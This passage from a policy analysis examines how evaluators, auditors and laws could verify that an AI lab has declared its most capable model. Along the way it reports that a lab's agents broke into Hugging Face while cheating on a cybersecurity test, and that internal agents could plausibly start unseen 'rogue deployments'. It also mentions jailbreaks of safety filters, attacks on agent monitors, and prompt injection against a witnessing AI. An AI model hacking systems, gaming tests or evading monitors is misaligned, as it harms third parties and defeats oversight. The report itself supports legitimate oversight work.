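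Baker and colleagues accept this limit. Their methods are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they see some benefit in leaving out smaller jobs, because that limits government intrusion. They think records from the chips or from network taps might also cover small-scale use of frontier models. Power sensors probably couldn't, because the power used by small jobs could fall within the margin of error.

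Small gaps can also add up. If the evaluator ignores gaps under 2%, the lab in the example can hide 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations each quarter. After a year, it could have hidden 2.5 × 10²⁵, more than the estimate for GPT-4. The evaluator should therefore keep a running total of unexplained work across quarters.

Some improvements don't involve training. For example, compute accounting would not have revealed the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If the claim is about the lab's strongest system, the declared list has to include harnesses too.

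The lab can also move work to machines it rents. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies, as well as AI developers, to declare large-scale computing. The evaluator could then compare the cloud company's account of what the lab rented with the lab's own. This wouldn't work if the cloud company doesn't take part, perhaps because it is in another country.

To find secret clusters, they suggest tracking AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed and inspecting a random sample along the way. Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace. Small data centers might also matter. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many locations with little loss of efficiency. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, which would soon make a fixed threshold for how much computing needs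 checking too high.

### Which model the lab's own staff use

Usage records can show which model the lab itself thinks is best. A lab's researchers have good reasons to use the strongest model available for their hardest problems. If the lab names model A as its most capable but its researchers do their hardest work with model F, the evaluator should ask why. Testing the lab's public products wouldn't reveal this mismatch. The evaluator might need only a short summary listing each model's hash, the number of staff requests it received and the computing power it used.

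The model that gets the most requests may not be the one that uses the most computing. Suppose A handles 90% of staff requests in a month and F handles 2%, but F uses half the computing because a few researchers leave it working on hard problems for days. The computing is probably better evidence of what the lab values, because the lab can't use chips for anything else while they run F. But F might also just be large and inefficient.

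Even accurate usage records can fail to show which model is the most capable. Staff may prefer a weaker model because it is faster or cheaper, or because their usual tools work best with it. They may use a new model heavily just to find its faults. The lab may also restrict its best model to a few people on a secret project, so that it accounts for very little of the company's total usage.

The evaluator should therefore look at people who can use both models and see which one they choose for similar tasks when speed and cost don't matter much. If only ten researchers can use F and nine of them have switched to it for their hardest work, that is much stronger evidence than F's small share of the total. Other decisions are informative too, such as which checkpoint the lab trains further and which model it uses to write training data for the next one.

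A lab that knows the evaluator is watching could tell its staff to use A. This would slow the lab's research, and many employees would know and could tell someone. An easier deception would be to run F on computers that don't keep usage records. The evaluator could discover this only through compute accounting or from a person.

Usage records can also reveal what a lab is working on. Cankaya discusses two systems that could limit this. Anthropic's Clio analyzes how customers use Claude and shows Anthropic's staff only high-level summaries. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, an AI model reads private files and can give only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. An evaluator could use a similar protocol to ask whether any undeclared model did more than 1% of the research staff's work. The lab might hide instructions in the files to make the AI answer falsely, so the evaluator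 would first have to test the system against such attacks.

### Letting everyone see the records

One plan for an AI agreement between the United States and China would avoid much of this secrecy by making nearly all frontier research public. It would separate data centers that only run approved models from those where companies do research and training. Anyone could read the research code, follow training runs as they happened, and pay to run experiments on unfinished checkpoints. A company hiding a training run would have to fool everyone who reads the records, which is harder than fooling a few auditors.

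The weights would stay secret because the plan limits data leaving the research data centers to about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, copying out a 4-terabyte model would take 46 days, even if nobody else used the connection.

The main drawback is that other developers would learn how to build similar models. By the plan's very rough estimate, two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The leaks would also help anyone running a secret data center, which the public records wouldn't cover. The plan's supporters accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. A lab that wanted to prove a single claim about its models would be unlikely to agree to so much openness.

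### How long a result stays true

A lab's strongest model can change while the evaluator is still writing the report. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If a lab's strongest model changes every 75 days on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that the model found to be strongest is still the strongest after t days is e^(−t/75).

| Time since the comparison | Chance that the result is still true |
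|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% |
| 7 days | 91% |
| 28 days | 69% |
| 90 days | 30% |

To keep this chance above 95%, the evaluator would have to repeat the comparison about every four days. The required interval is probably shorter, because a lab's internal models can improve between releases. But a small improvement doesn't matter if the claim allows a margin of a few points.

Thorough testing is too slow for such a schedule. The European code of practice suggests 20 business days, which is about 28 calendar days. Under the same assumptions, almost a third of comparisons that took that long would be out of date by the day they ended.

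Repeating only part of the work would help. Baker and colleagues mention testing models at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance instead of on fixed dates. A lab could agree to report any checkpoint that beats the named model by the agreed margin in its own tests. The evaluator would then compare just those two models on the same secret questions, and run the full comparison only a few times a year. Weekly roots would help show whether the lab had reported the new checkpoint promptly.

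Old records would remain useful after a result expired. In Cankaya's design, the evaluator can examine them again later with better software, so a lab that cheats today risks being caught by methods that don't exist yet. Any certificate should still state the date to which it applies, and readers should treat one that is several months old mainly as evidence about the past.

### Cost and readiness

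Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system of this kind, and its designers are fairly open about that. The table gives their own assessments.

| Method | Readiness | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Records built into AI chips | Existing security features are unlikely to be robust enough (Baker and colleagues) | Replacing 4 million chips would cost about $120 billion |
| Network taps | Buildable in principle from off-the-shelf parts, but the full design still needs testing (Cankaya) | Should cost under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
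| Power and other sensors | Important estimation problems remain unsolved (Baker and colleagues) | Up to one sensor per chip, or far fewer with larger errors |
| Storing usage data for later checks | Several ways to protect sensitive data exist (Baker and colleagues) | About 0.01% of the cost of running the model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training compute | Research groups are discussing them (*AViD Workshop 2026*) | No estimate |
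| Verified rules for all data-center computing | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Major investment in new infrastructure |

The estimates for network taps are design goals, and Cankaya invites other experts to find mistakes in the draft. The draft's plan for comparing a data center's resources with its output is only a short outline. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still listed evidence about how much computing training used as a direction for future research.

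These assessments mostly assume the very difficult case where a government, its chip makers, its cloud companies and its AI labs all cheat together. A regulator checking one lab in its own country may be able to trust the chip maker and the cloud company. Baker and colleagues note that an evaluator doesn't need external sensors if it trusts the counters built into the chips. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices already contain much of the data needed for a rough calculation. Such a regulator could probably start looking for large undeclared training runs much sooner than the table suggests, though it would still miss a declared model that the lab had secretly trained for a few more hours.

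## What auditors, staff and the law can add

Some secret training is too brief for power meters to detect, but the engineers who did it would know, as would whoever approved the chip time and anyone who used the resulting model. An external auditor working at the company can look for traces of such training in documents and conversations. This evidence is less exact than a hash, but it can point to a model that isn't on the declared list.

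### How an auditor could find an undeclared model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check AI developers' safety claims using deep access to private information. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the institute that tested the Gemini model in OpenMined's double-blind pilot. The paper warns of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treats the result as true of the whole company. Even a correct finding about the flagship may mislead, because one of the company's other models may be riskier.

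An auditor with access can look for these other models in company records such as computing budgets, approvals of training runs, release checklists and meeting notes. The company wrote most of these to run its business, so making them all agree with a false list of models would take much more work than writing the list.

Suppose a lab declares models A to E, and the auditor wants to know whether there is a sixth. It could proceed like this:

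1. It reads the computing budgets and notes every project that received a large share.
2. It picks employees from teams that have little to do with each other, such as safety testing, infrastructure and product planning, and interviews them separately.
3. It asks all of them the same concrete questions, such as which model they used for their hardest task last week.
4. It compares their answers with the documents, the usage records and the declared list. If the infrastructure team mentions a project that the safety testers have never heard of, the auditor asks to test the model it produced.

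Concrete questions are better than asking whether the lab has a stronger model, because an employee who thinks of an unfinished checkpoint as an experiment might honestly answer no. Some mismatches will also be innocent, for example if two teams use different code names for the same model.

If 5% of employees know about the sixth model, an auditor who interviews 30 employees at random has a 79% chance of including at least one who knows. If only ten people in a company of 4,000 know, the chance falls to about 7%, so the auditor should pick people by their role. If the company picks the interviewees, it can leave out everyone who knows.

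A company can also refuse to hand over a document or make an employee available. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Without this rule, a company with something to hide would lose little by refusing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are their own loose estimates.

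| Level | Time | Main access | Can it find an undeclared model? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of one system, some documents, staff interviews | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, computing records, broader interviews | No, if the company conceals it | $1 million or more |
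| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Yes, if training it took a lot of computing and the accounting works | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Yes, even after a fairly small training run | Several million dollars a year |

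An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, and might turn up a model the company forgot to list. But the auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it.

Deliberate concealment becomes hard only at AAL-3. In the paper's example, an AAL-3 auditor confirms that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. That check would still miss a short run that turned a declared model into a stronger one. When the stakes are very high, Brundage and colleagues wouldn't expect AAL-3 to be enough for someone who thinks the company will cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 is for that situation, but even AAL-4 can't rule out a completely new way to cheat.

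"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The paper, published in January 2026, says AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. So even a company that met the near-term goal could hide its strongest model from its auditors.

### What companies have let reviewers see

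OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company reports giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It names the British and American government institutes among its partners. Early checkpoints let testers see how a model changes during training, but OpenAI chooses which ones to share.

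Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the two government institutes non-public versions of their safety filters, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies then strengthened the filters. This work was valuable, but the testers were examining the protections around known models, not looking for unknown ones.

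METR has gone further with Anthropic by reviewing the company's reasoning about risk. For one review, Anthropic gave METR a risk report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also reports on its website that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

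Even a careful review can miss a stronger model that the lab is already using. In May, METR (2026) summarized the section it had reviewed as an argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. By then Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for more than two months, and Mythos was the stronger model in METR's tests.

A broader exercise came closer to examining each lab's best model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The exercise shows that four competitors will let the same outsider test unreleased models. The private information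 about usage could also help METR check whether a company had a more capable model than the one it shared.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The pledges came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

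By the end of November, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Model behavior and resistance to attacks | More limited than METR's |
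| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints and data |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's tools |

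METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most open of these. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

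Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company chose this approach because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. Not every evaluator is as free to publish as METR. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission, according to Reuters.

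OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what limited its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims and specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavorable.

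The restrictions on talking to staff seem especially important for finding a hidden model. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

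In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of what Altman promised. That judgment looks right, because employees can normally talk to their colleagues without asking permission, and an auditor looking for contradictions between teams needs to be able to do the same.

The four tasks at OpenAI do not include checking whether the company has listed all its models. METR will study the largest reinforcement learning run, but if OpenAI decides which run that is, METR needs another way to confirm that it is the largest. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed because it may hear about models that no report mentions while working there. But if Anthropic kept a project secret from its own risk assessment teams, METR would probably not hear of it either.

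### What the law requires

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering internal models. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what developers must disclose about internal models, so a developer can describe the risks without naming its strongest model. As signed in 2025, the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check the summary.

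New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Charnock and colleagues list it among the laws that require developers to report privately to regulators, and they hope their proposals will help developers decide what to include in these reports. They found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models under any of these laws, so a New York regulator will probably also depend on what each company chooses to tell it.

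Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must report to the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. The report could reveal that a company used one model to build another, but it doesn't have to rank the company's models or identify the strongest.

The code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) describes it as an open question whether the act covers models that never leave the company. One argument for coverage is that the act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service", which could include using a system themselves. But the act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. A lab whose strongest model does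 only AI research, the use that worries many safety researchers most, could try to rely on these exemptions.

An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 can provide the outside check that a reporting duty lacks. But the auditor would need authority to look beyond the models the company submits to catch an undeclared one. A legally required audit at AAL-1 would miss the same things as a voluntary one at that level.

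### Rules that begin when a model is released

Legal duties attached to a model's public release don't apply while the model is internal, and never apply to a model that the company doesn't release. Release is a convenient point for such duties because companies already test models and publish safety reports then. But the duties also add work when staff are already rushing to meet a deadline, so companies are likely to do that work badly. Burdensome duties also give a company one more reason to keep a model to itself.

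Starting the duties when staff first use a model would cover the risky period, but it would create another rush and could delay research. Companies would also resist announcing unreleased models immediately. A regular report, perhaps every quarter, seems more practical. It could cover any internal model that is much more capable than the public ones and has been in use by staff for longer than a set period. The company could wait a few months before disclosing the details, which would protect some of its plans. If AI progress sped up sharply, the reports would need to be more frequent.

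But "way more capable" is hard to define. Suppose the law used the Epoch Capabilities Index and set the threshold at one year of progress. The index gives GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) a score of 166, so a year is worth about 15 points. Just before its release, Astra was only 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, so the rule would not have covered it. A threshold of 3 points would have, but it would also cover many minor upgrades, and 3 points is less than the uncertainty in some of the scores.

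A general index can also miss a specialized model, and OpenAI's unnamed internal model may turn out to be one. The law could instead use a fixed threshold, such as the ability to do most of an AI engineer's job, but regulators would have to trust whoever ran the test, usually the company.

Charnock and colleagues avoid the problem by focusing on what a model does. Their proposals cover any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, creating training data or maintaining important infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. They want developers to answer questions about such models in four categories:

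- capabilities, such as how the models relate to the public ones and how they score on a few benchmarks;
- usage, such as which tasks the models do and how long they work without human guidance;
- safety measures, such as how the company monitors the models and has tried to defeat its own monitoring;
- governance, such as roughly how many employees have access and which uses the company forbids.

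The most useful answers for identifying the strongest model would be the benchmark scores and the share of internal computing that goes to these models. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that the best models may score close to the maximum on the benchmarks they name. The definition also leaves out a strong checkpoint that nobody has used yet. Since the company answers the questions itself, somebody else would have to check the answers.

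### Objections to letting outsiders in

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR now works inside two competitors, so one careless remark could reveal a training method. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different parts of the company. Software such as PySyft could let auditors query records without seeing them. These precautions reduce the risk, but splitting up the information makes it harder for any one auditor to notice that two accounts disagree. At least one person on the audit team should therefore be able to see the full list of projects.

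The opposite worry is that auditors will be too friendly. Companies currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined.

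METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That removes the most direct conflict of interest. But the developer was involved in 12 of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, and an evaluator that offended a company could find its next evaluation much harder to do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the company to pay. They also propose a body that audits the auditors. Such rules would help most if they also stopped companies from dropping auditors over unwelcome findings.

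Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six-person METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but searching for a stronger model is a narrower job. Six people could do a fair amount of it if they went straight to the computing budgets, the access lists and the researchers who do the hardest work. They would still need technical help to check whether the budgets were accurate.

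Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure could speed up a race. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals may feel compelled to do the same. They propose publishing only broad summaries and giving the sensitive figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Secrecy doesn't prevent racing either, since OpenAI says it started its Navier–Stokes project because of a rumor. A confidential report to a regulator seems unlikely to do more harm than the rumors already circulating.

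### Penalties for leaving a model out

A company decides whether to declare a model partly by weighing what it gains from secrecy against what it risks. If hiding a model is worth B dollars and the chance of getting caught is p, a fine F makes hiding unprofitable only if

p × F > B

If a lab gains $50 million by keeping a model secret and has a 30% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed about $167 million to outweigh the gain. As signed, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $300,000 per violation, which would hardly matter to a large AI company.

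A company that is caught may also lose customers, government contracts and the trust of its own staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a pattern of lost control over its systems. The suit is about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, not an omitted model, but it shows that a lab can face more than a small fine.

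A ban on false statements doesn't stop a company from staying silent. The evaluator should therefore ask a named executive for a signed statement. It could state that, as of a given date, the declared list includes every model that beat the named model by more than the agreed margin in the company's own tests. Leaving out such a model would then make the statement false. Without wording this specific, the executive could later claim that an unfinished checkpoint didn't count as a model.

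OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already uses formal statements in a limited way. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can publicly report that it declined.

### Employees who report a hidden model

Every employee who knows about a hidden model could report it. Suppose 100 people know, and each has a 1% chance of telling a regulator or an evaluator within a year. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If better protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to 95%. The company could reduce that to 26% by telling only ten people, but a model that only ten people could use would be much less valuable. Employees influence one another, so these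 figures are only a rough guide.

Fear of losing their jobs, however, discourages employees from speaking. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

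As signed, SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who just uses a hidden model might not qualify. Broader protection would be better, because the people most likely to know about such a model are the researchers who trained it and the staff who run the chips.

Brundage and colleagues propose paying bounties to people who disclose computing that a company hasn't accounted for. Bounties might attract false claims, so each disclosure should include details an evaluator can check, such as the project's name, the cluster it ran on and the dates. The evaluator could then examine a few days of records from one cluster instead of searching a whole quarter's records.
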